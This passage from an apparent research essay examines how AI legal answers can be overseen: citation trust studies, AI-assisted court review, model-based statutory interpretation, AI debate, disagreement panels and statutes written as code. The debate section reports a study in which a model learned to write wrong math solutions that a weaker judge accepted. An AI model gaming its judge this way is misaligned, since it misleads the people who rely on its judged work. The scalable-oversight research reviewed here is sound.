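Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five, shown as small numbers. In some groups the researchers replaced the relevant citations with ones from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

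People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers report that even irrelevant citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The relevant citations had not shaped the answers either, because the chatbot wrote each answer before the researchers' software searched Google for web pages that matched it. None of the citations was therefore faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition.

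Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (about 10%). "Checking" meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see a web address, so presumably even fewer read the page. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues think this is because doubtful readers are the ones who check, though seeing the address may also have lowered some people's trust. Average trust was 7.55 when participants checked an irrelevant citation, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation.

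*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relationship between citation rate and accuracy across six chatbots, so it doesn't support trusting answers because they cite sources. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 98% and was right 85% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro had a citation rate of 85% and was right 94% of the time. With only six systems, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

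In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. A source should help when it contradicts the answer. But if the provision's meaning is contested, a reader who opens the statute will find exactly the words the system quoted, and checking could make her more confident in the system's reading, even though another is defensible.

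### How often readers look

In everyday use, people rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results. Participants clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. The researchers counted only the first three sources, and many of the searches were probably about things not worth checking.

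People may check more when their task is to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of each answer, but did not mention the references to them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students were still satisfied, mostly rating the systems above 4 out of 5. With only 12 participants, the result is preliminary.

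Experts skip checks too. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 77% of 30 academic peer reviewers said they do not thoroughly check a paper's references. Lawyers have more to lose, because a court can punish them for a false citation. A bad experience may also make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported verifying more often. But they had learned to look out for invented cases, which a quotation check already catches.

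### Law students and debt cases

The closest test of legal review comes from Los Angeles. When a company sues someone over a debt and the defendant never responds, the court can grant a default judgment, which lets the company collect without a trial. Court staff must first confirm that the company's documents meet California's legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an AI assistant for this job.

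For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the case files in support. A model first picks out the relevant passages, and a program discards any it cannot find in the original documents. The model then writes its explanation from the remaining passages.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, students judged about 94% of the requirements correctly on average, compared with 88% without it, and took a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but also accepted some that students working without it avoided.

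This is good evidence that quotations help people check facts, but much weaker evidence about contested law, because lawyers and judges had settled what the requirements meant before the trial began. They wrote detailed guidelines, and the research assistants who applied them to the case files marked only 11 of 8,400 items "unclear". A typical item asked whether a sworn statement confirmed the date of the last payment. The researchers describe one requirement, tracing who had owned the debt, as needing substantial additional reasoning. Accuracy on that requirement did not improve significantly, but only six reviews in each group involved such a defect.

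Even these guidelines depend on how the law is interpreted. Worledge and colleagues mention that several of the court's judges were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay requirements, which limit the use of secondhand evidence. A sworn statement that passes today might fail under that reading. A student who compared the quoted statement with the guidelines would not learn from either that judges were reconsidering the rule.

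### An experiment still to run

Nobody appears to have tested whether lawyers or judges notice an unstated premise about what the law means. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that much of the research on sources uses general-knowledge or fact-checking questions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* lists practicing lawyers and judicial officers among the groups still to study.

A simple experiment could test whether lawyers notice the hidden step. Researchers would show one group an answer that quotes the exemption for "charities and schools registered before 2020" and concludes that a charity registered in 2023 is exempt. They would ask the lawyers whether they would rely on the answer, and count how many mentioned that the date might apply to charities as well as schools. A second group would see the same answer with an explicit statement that it reads the date as applying only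 to schools. Both groups would also get some easy questions, such as the one about the 25-year-old senator, so that a lawyer who objected to everything would not get a perfect score.

The result is difficult to predict. Lawyers learn to look for the other side's reading, so they may do much better than the public. But a lawyer acting for the charity wants the exemption to apply, and may not look hard for problems with a favorable answer. People also usually use AI systems to save time, so they may not spend much of it checking the answer.

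Professional rules might make this worse. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), guidance from the American Bar Association makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, and lets a lawyer check less if earlier testing of the tool gave her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". This is sensible for routine work, but if the earlier tests used questions with known answers, a high score is a poor reason to check less when the provision's meaning is contested.

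### Who looks for the other reading in court?

A judge can also quote a statute without defending her reading of it. But when both sides have lawyers, other people get several chances to object.

The opposing lawyer would be the first to notice, because her client pays her to find the reading that helps him. If the tax authority treats its view of the date as obvious, the charity's lawyer will tell the judge it isn't. She can also supply any words that a selective quotation leaves out. John Yates's lawyers, for example, had good reason to mention the words about falsifying records and making false entries.

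When judges on a panel disagree, a dissent puts the losing argument on record, as Justice Gorsuch's did in *Pulsifer*. But a trial judge normally sits alone, so there is no colleague to dissent.

An appeal can expose a premise that everyone in the lower courts took for granted. In *For Women Scotland*, all four Scottish judges took the same view of how clear a statutory exception must be, so no dissent drew attention to it. The UK Supreme Court then rejected that view.

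When courts apply precedent, they test an earlier reading of the law against facts its author did not have in mind, such as a charity that registered in 2015 and again in 2023. Published decisions also make conflicts visible, as with the circuit split over the "safety valve". But two tenants who get opposite answers from the same chatbot will probably never find out about the conflict.

Finally, the legislature can change the words. Title VII's deadline for complaints ran from when the unlawful employment practice "occurred". In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that unequal pay "occurred" when the employer set it. That made Lilly Ledbetter's claim too late, although she had learned of the difference only near the end of her career. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that each unequal paycheck was a new violation, and she called on Congress to act. In January 2009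 Congress amended the law to adopt essentially that reading, although the change did not help Ledbetter's own claim.

A user reading a single AI answer has none of these checks. She can ask the chatbot to argue the other side, but only if she suspects there is one. Developers could try to recreate some of the checks by having AI systems argue against each other, but Suttle and Lillis found that AI models acting as judges tend to favor the better advocate.

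### The dispute over AI interpretation

Scholars disagree about whether courts should use language models to interpret legal texts. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made the best-known case for it in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They argue that models can estimate what the words of a contract mean more cheaply than existing methods, and that a model trained on billions of texts is a better guide to usage than a few dictionary editors. They would leave the final choice to the judge.

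Arbel and Hoffman discuss insurance claims after Hurricane Katrina, where the question was whether "flood" includes a man-made disaster. A language model represents each phrase as a list of numbers, and phrases with related meanings tend to have similar lists. They used ten models to measure how close the insurance clause's list was to the lists for various natural and man-made causes of flooding. Natural and man-made causes were mixed together when ranked by closeness, and Arbel and Hoffman took this as support for the view that a flood can be man-made.

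In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) repeated Arbel and Hoffman's measurement with different technical settings. Changing how they scaled the results weakened the finding. Changing the point from which they measured similarity made the results fail Arbel and Hoffman's quality check, and changing both reversed the finding. Each setting was reasonable, and a judge who saw only the final chart would not have known that anyone had chosen the settings.

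Grimmelmann and colleagues also object that nobody has shown what such measurements measure. There is no agreed list of correct meanings to compare them with. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who favors AI judging, gave the model Claude the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases. Claude agreed with the Court in 27, and in the other ten Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive. It may have been, but he is then using his own judgment as the standard of accuracy, not the Court's decisions.

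Their larger argument is that a good opinion used to be evidence that someone had worked through the law, just as a good essay was evidence that a student knew the material, but a model can now produce the text without that work. They imagine a judge who lets her pet octopus pick the winner and then writes a flawless opinion, and they conclude that she has not done legal reasoning. In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) raises the related possibility that law draws its authority partly from human deliberation. If he is right, an AI ruling might lack that authority even if its reasoning were perfect.

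An overseer can use the most practical suggestion from Grimmelmann and colleagues without settling that question. They have no similar objection when a party to a case presents a model's output as evidence, because the other side can attack it. Trademark lawyers already attack consumer surveys this way, arguing over the wording of individual questions. With a model, an opponent could ask why the expert chose it over another, or what happens if the question changes slightly. When a judge consults a chatbot in her office, nobody asks her such questions before she decides.

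Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that no measurement could remove the judge's choice, because words have meaning only in context and someone must decide which context counts. In *Bostock*, one disagreement was whether public attitudes toward homosexuality in 1964 help to show what the statute meant. Anyone who asks a model what the statute meant must choose whether to include those attitudes in the prompt. If every judge used the same model and prompt, their answers would be more consistent, but the model's developers and whoever wrote the prompt would be making choices that judges now make. Pruss and Allen accept that judges will use models, like dictionaries, as flawed evidence of what a word means, but they would never let a model decide whether the word covers the case.

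Kieffaber (2025), by contrast, would let AI decide every case. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, he imagines a new country in which human legislators write the laws and a model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask it whether a planned action is legal, and it answers exactly as it would later rule. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the ordinary meaning of the text, really want predictability, which Judge.AI would provide perfectly. In his view, safeguards such as the separation of powers exist to limit human error, so this country could do without them.

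A tenant who can learn the ruling in advance is better off than one who has to guess which of two defensible readings a judge will choose. But Kieffaber asks the reader to assume that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect accuracy, and nobody agrees on what an accurate reading of a contested provision would be. Human legislators could still correct a reading they disliked, but they would be less likely to hear about it, because his hypothetical country has abolished lawyers as well as judges, leaving no opposing counsel and no dissenting judges.

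### Do human judges meet this standard?

A defender of AI might say that this holds models to a higher standard than people. Caputo's comparison of models with judges gives this some support, because both must go beyond what past examples settle. Judges also hide their premises. Judge Newsom, who has consulted chatbots himself, complained that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

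In 2022 a federal trial judge in Florida struck down the requirement to wear masks on public transportation. Her decision depended partly on the meaning of "sanitation" in the statute. As Pruss and Allen describe it, she found one sense that meant cleaning and another that meant keeping things clean, and thought that only the second could include masks. She chose the first because it was more common in a database of English texts. Pruss and Allen call this cherry-picking. But she had published her method, so other scholars could run their own analyses, two of which reached the opposite conclusion. The appeals court never ruled on the word because the mandate had expired.

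So the objection holds for individual judges, and requiring quotations would not have improved this opinion much. The useful comparison is between whole systems of review, which vary as much among human institutions as between people and machines.

| | Contested appeal | Debt case with no response | AI-assisted brief | Tenant's chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone argue for the other reading? | Yes | No | Usually | No |
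| Can outsiders read the reasons? | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Who else can disagree? | Other judges, then often a higher court | A higher court, if the defendant comes forward | The judge, then a higher court | Anyone she thinks to ask |
| Does it guide later cases? | Yes | No | Only through the court's decision | No |

The debt cases show how badly a human system can work without an opponent. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases filed in the Los Angeles court, and the court's attorneys spend about four minutes reviewing each request for default judgment. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, while another 10% awarded the company too much money. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects of the most serious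 kind. An AI assistant that quotes the files would probably improve this system, because few other checks are working.

Replacing the judges in a contested appeal with one model would rule out dissent and could rule out further appeal, even if the model quoted every provision perfectly. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a brief leaves those checks in place. If the brief hides a premise, the other side has good reason to point it out.

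The tenant's position is the hardest to judge because she often has no other source of advice. Roughly three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one person who cannot afford a lawyer. A chatbot that accurately quotes the housing code may well leave her better informed. But if the provision's meaning is contested and her case goes to court, she may first learn of the other reading from her landlord's lawyer.

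## What could be required besides a quotation?

The tenant would be better prepared if the chatbot had told her about the landlord's reading. An overseer who cannot supply an opposing lawyer could still require more than a quotation, such as a stated premise, a second AI system that argues against the first, a measure of disagreement, a refusal to answer in some cases, or a version of the statute that a computer can run.

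### A stated premise and the case against it

The easiest requirement to add is that the system state the interpretation its conclusion relies on. If it tells the charity that the charity is exempt, it must also say that it takes "registered before 2020" to apply only to schools. A person or a program can then check whether the conclusion follows from that interpretation.

The overseer can also test whether the answer depends on the stated premise. She asks the question again and tells the system to assume that the date limits charities too. If the system still answers "exempt", the stated premise did not produce the answer. A changed answer does not rule out that the system picked the premise to suit a conclusion it already favored.

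Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a model that answered without stating its premise. In the insurance dispute about the trampoline, it replied that installing one can be part of landscaping, and gave a tidy explanation with no qualification. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. If the model had stated its premise, it might have said that the policy covers the trampoline if "landscaping" includes any reshaping of a yard, but not if it means only work with plants and soil. The contractor and the insurer would then know what they disagreed about.

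Sometimes the developer chooses the premise for every answer. Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation, such as following the text closely or following its purpose, among the decisions designers face when aligning AI systems with the law. A tax authority, for example, could set its system to read every exemption narrowly. Users could not discover this from a single answer, because its quotations would all be genuine, so the answer should disclose the setting.

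Stating one premise does not reveal that there is another, so the overseer could also require the strongest contrary reading, with the quotations that support it. An answer that found John Yates guilty would then have to address the words about falsifying records, which a shortened quotation leaves out. The overseer can check those words and confirm that the contrary reading leads to the opposite result, but she cannot easily check that it is the strongest one. A system that has already reached a conclusion may give a weak contrary reading, and only someone who knows the field would notice what was missing.

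### The duty to disclose adverse authority

Lawyers already have a limited duty to disclose law that hurts their own case. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states have adopted in various versions, requires a lawyer to tell the court about any authority she knows of from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to her client, if the other side has not mentioned it. She may then argue that the authority is wrong or that her case is different. The official comment justifies the duty by calling legal argument "a discussion seeking to determine the legal premises properly applicable to the case".

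The rule would need two changes to suit an AI system. It covers only authority the lawyer knows about, and it is hard to say what a model knows. An AI version should cover whatever a competent search of a named database would find. The rule also covers only controlling authority. In early 2023, a prosecutor in Florida who argued for the government's reading of the "safety valve" had to disclose the Eleventh Circuit's decision against it, but a prosecutor in Texas did not, because the Fifth Circuit's law controlled there. An AI system answering the same question in Texas should mention the Eleventh Circuit's decision anyway, since a contrary decision by another court of appeals is some of the best evidence that a provision is contested.

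A program can confirm that the adverse cases exist and contain the quoted words, but it cannot prove that the system left none out. The overseer can make omissions easier to catch by requiring the system to record its searches and then rerunning them herself. She can also use a citator, a database that lists the later decisions citing a case and flags those that disagreed with it. A search still cannot find a good argument that no court has considered yet.

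### Two systems arguing

If an AI system cannot be trusted to argue against its own answer, a second system can do it. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who knew less than the debaters could still find the truth.

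Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with people in all the roles, including members of New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story about 28,000 characters long. The judge, who had not read the story, chose between two answers to a question about it. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of exact quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the words came from the story.

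The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. Her score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p was her final probability for the correct answer and t was the number of extra rounds she requested. She did best by reporting her true confidence and not requesting needless rounds. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned to the correct answer half the time.

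Judges chose correctly in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with one adviser, although the debates revealed only about 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage (78%, compared with 80% for the single adviser). GPT-4 chose less useful quotations and often repeated them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. Each debate had three rounds. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the model judges were told to trust only verified quotations. The table gives the percentage of questions judges answered correctly.

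| Help available to the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues think the quotation check was essential. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge would have had no way to find out. When human judges still chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations.

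### Why a hidden story is not like a contested statute

In both experiments the judge did not have the text, so she learned something new from each quotation. In *Pulsifer* all nine justices had the whole statute, and a quotation from it could at most have drawn their attention to words they had overlooked.

The researchers also chose questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues used only those that every reader with enough time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it excludes questions that resemble a judicial split, where readers with plenty of time still disagree. Even so, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the marked answer as completely arguable about 10% of the time. In those debates, the judge had to guess what the question's author had meant. Michael and colleagues point out that a deployed system could not settle an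 ambiguous question this way, because the answer would depend on why the user was asking.

The theory behind debate also assumes that one side is defending something false. Neither side in *Pulsifer* was lying about the statute, and the better reading of "and" may not be easier to defend.

Some later experiments let the judge see everything, as a court does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticize it before a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five model combinations. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking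 them.

A legal judge can check that a critic's quotation is real. Checking that the critic reads it correctly brings back the original problem.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known facts in science and technology, before and after reading a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. The final accuracy is not much above the 50% expected from guessing, though about half the participants had started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 more accurately than one adviser did, even when they began with strong opinions.

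Among the model judges in Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that might be due to chance.

Developers can also use debate in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 75% instead of 73%. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but left no room for explanations as detailed as Gorsuch's dissent in *Pulsifer*.

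All these tasks had right answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, came closer to contested law by having four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They could not measure accuracy, so they measured which side won. The models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already favored, but another model rated their arguments for the opposing position as better written. Someone using such a debate to settle a contested provision might learn which reading the debaters preferred and mistake it for the better one.

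Debate is still useful in contested law for bringing out the other reading, but this may not require a long exchange. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges did about as well when they read a separate case for each side as when the debaters answered each other. If the same is true in law, one contrary reading by an independent system would give the overseer most of the benefit of a debate.

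The arguments would still come from advocates of unequal skill. Suttle and Lillis gave all their AI advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, but this did little to help the weaker ones catch up. So the stronger advocates probably owed much of their success to presentation.

A better test for law would use cases with published dissents and measure whether the debate raised the dissent's main arguments. Researchers could score that without deciding which side was right.

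### Measuring how much readers disagree

An overseer can also ask several models the same question and count their answers, as He and colleagues did when they asked AI graders whether chatbot responses complied with Anthropic's rules.

They scored disagreement with a standard measure called entropy. If a share p of the panel answers yes, the score is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. With five members, one dissenter gives 0.72 and two give 0.97.

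Besides the panel of five models, the researchers had a single model answer twelve times, each time with a different instruction about how to interpret rules. They told it to read the rules narrowly once and broadly once, and took the other ten instructions from Scalia and Garner's canons. To save computing, they ran all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and only the five most disputed rules on the full set of 5,000.

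Disagreement that shows up in one panel may not show up in another. One rule required the chatbot to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". The five models split over it in more than 85% of conversations. But in a separate test on 1,000 conversations, where one model applied the rule under various instructions about interpretation, the rule's disagreement score never rose above 0.029, the lowest for any rule. Apparently each model interpreted the rule in its own consistent way, and the instructions hardly changed that. An overseer who used only the single-model panel would have thought the rule was clear.

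An instruction can lead some graders to agree but also divide a panel that agreed before, so He and colleagues subtracted the disagreement each instruction created from the disagreement it removed. For the rule about "humanity's benefit", only one of the twelve instructions, the one about giving effect to every word, removed more disagreement than it created.

Their other remedy was to rewrite the rules. They trained a small model to do this with group relative policy optimization, rewarding it mainly for wording that produced the same verdict under all twelve instructions and partly for staying close to the original text. The table shows the best rewrites, shortened here, and their average disagreement scores on the 5,000 conversations.

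| The response must originally... | Score | Rewritten, it must... | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | not infringe on them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain anything that violates it | 0.051 |
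| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared these versions thought they kept the original meaning, but I don't think the first one did.

The new rule on torture requires less than the original. A pancake recipe does not oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it plainly obeys the new one. The disagreement went away because the new rule removed the difficult question. He and colleagues noticed a change of meaning there too. They also tried asking a model for rewrites without training it, but this worked badly, and one version of the rule about long-term risks required "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

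A developer may rewrite its own rules and a legislature may amend a statute, but a legal research tool may do neither. If the tool reworded the exemption as "charities, and schools registered before 2020", its panel would probably agree, but the charity would win only because the tool had added a comma. Testing the rewording is still worthwhile, because if the comma ends the disagreement, the overseer has found the source of the ambiguity.

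Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement, because similar models can share a bias. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading models often agreed strongly when they graded debates, partly because they came from the same family. Of He and colleagues' five models, two were versions of Qwen and two were versions of Gemma. In the study of divided appeals described earlier, three models agreed with one another far more often than with the courts. The overseer should mix model families and collect the answers separately. When panels of similar models discussed their answers in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, minority members who were right abandoned their answers more often than members who were wrong corrected theirs.

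### When the system should decline to choose

A system can also decline to give a conclusion or refer the question to a person. Khan and colleagues' results show why this is appealing. When they dropped every judgment that a human judge had made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges had answered 94% of those correctly.

A developer can build such a threshold into training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A system that is right with probability p scores an average of p − c(1 − p) points by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%.

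For a contested provision, someone must first decide what counts as a correct reading. If it is the one the next court will adopt, p is a forecast of that court's decision and the threshold makes sense. If the law permits both readings, neither should be penalized. The system's confidence may also be a poor guide, since the models tested on French judgments were no less confident when the experts disagreed.

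Basing referral on things that somebody else can observe would be safer. A system might have to refer a question whenever courts have split on it, no controlling decision exists, or a mixed panel of models disagrees. One quotation from the Fifth Circuit and one from the Eleventh are enough to prove that courts disagreed about the safety valve, though they cannot show which reading is correct. Requiring this evidence would also discourage a system from calling every difficult question contested to avoid mistakes.

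Referring a contested question works only if there is someone to refer it to. A judge has to decide the case, and in France one who refuses because the law is silent or obscure can be prosecuted under Article 4 of the Civil Code. If a tenant has no lawyer, a chatbot that tells her to consult one may leave her without help.

A system can often help a user without deciding which reading of the law is correct. If one section of the housing code gives her thirty days to appeal and another gives her fourteen, the system can quote both and tell her to file within fourteen days, which meets both deadlines. Not every dispute has a safe option like this, but a system should look for one before it declines to help.

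### Writing the statute as a program

The last possible requirement is a translation of the statute into code. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a logic program that encoded much of the British Nationality Act. Given the facts about a person, the program could work out whether they were a British citizen and list the rules it had used. More recently, researchers at the French institute Inria designed Catala, a programming language for statutes. It places each piece of code beside the passage it implements, so that a lawyer and a programmer can review them together.

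Once the statute is written as a program, a computer can fully check the deduction from facts to conclusion and run thousands of invented cases to look for absurd results. But the programmer has to choose an interpretation for every line, and the computer will apply it even if it is a bad one.

The safety valve requires at least two such choices. The programmer must decide whether "does not have" applies to each item on the list or only to the combination. She must also decide whether a conviction too old to add any points can still be a "3-point offense". These two choices produce four possible programs. The table shows their results for two defendants, who each finished a two-year prison sentence twenty years ago.

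| "Does not have" applies to | Old conviction is a "3-point offense" | No other record | Also three recent two-point offenses, one violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item | No | Meets the criterion | Fails |
| Each item | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| The combination | No | Meets | Meets |
| The combination | Yes | Meets | Fails |

All four programs run without errors, and each could display the same quotation beside its code. An overseer who saw only one of them would find its result logical and might not realize that the programmer had made two disputed choices.

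Code can still settle part of a legal argument. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, could check Justice Kagan's claim that Pulsifer's reading makes item A redundant. If the definition of "3-point offense" excludes old convictions, the prover would confirm the claim. Otherwise, it would find a counterexample like the one in Gorsuch's dissent. The justices would then have had to argue only about which definition was right and how much redundancy should matter.

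Some words are hard to handle this way. A program for a housing code can calculate how long a landlord took to repair the heating, but not whether that time was "reasonable". The programmer can have the program ask the user, which leaves the judgment to the user, or set a fixed number of days, which adds a rule that the legislature did not enact.

### A filled-in record for *Pulsifer*

Most of these additions can fit on one page. Suppose a lawyer asked an AI system in the summer of 2023, while Pulsifer v. United States was before the Supreme Court, whether Mark Pulsifer met the first safety-valve criterion. The record below gives the government's answer. A record for Pulsifer's side would have almost the same entries in a different order.

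| Entry | Content | What a clerk or program can verify | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 18 U.S.C. § 3553(f)(1): he "does not have" A, B "and" C | The words, and that this version was in force | Whether other provisions matter |
| Facts | Two three-point offenses, six points in total, no violent two-point offense | That they match the court's records | Whether the points were calculated correctly |
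| Interpretive premise | "Does not have" applies to each item separately | That reversing it reverses the conclusion | Whether it is the better reading |
| Main reason | Otherwise A would be redundant | That this follows if a "3-point offense" must add three points | Whether it must, and how much redundancy matters |
| Contrary reading | Only the combination disqualifies him; other criteria use "or", and courts should resolve doubt in his favor | That the other criteria use "or" | Whether this is the strongest contrary case, and whether real doubt remains |
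| Supporting authority | Fifth, Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Circuits | That the decisions exist and are still in force | Whether their reasoning is sound |
| Adverse authority | Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | The same, and that a repeated search finds no others | Whether their reasoning is better |
| Conclusion | He does not meet the criterion; on the contrary reading, he does | Both deductions | Which one to rely on |
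| Status | Contested; refer to a lawyer | That the courts of appeals are split four to three | Which reading the Supreme Court will choose |

A quotation alone would have supplied only the first row. The record for the 25-year-old who wants to be a senator could be almost as short, because there is no serious contrary reading of the age requirement to report.

The Supreme Court's March 2024 decision changed several rows. The system could now quote the holding in support of its premise, and a trial judge would have to accept it. The row about redundancy could still be disputed. If a defendant's only conviction led to a two-year sentence that he finished twenty years ago, he meets the criterion under Kagan's definition of a "3-point offense" but not under Gorsuch's. Pulsifer had no such conviction, so a prosecutor might argue that Kagan's definition was not part of the holding.
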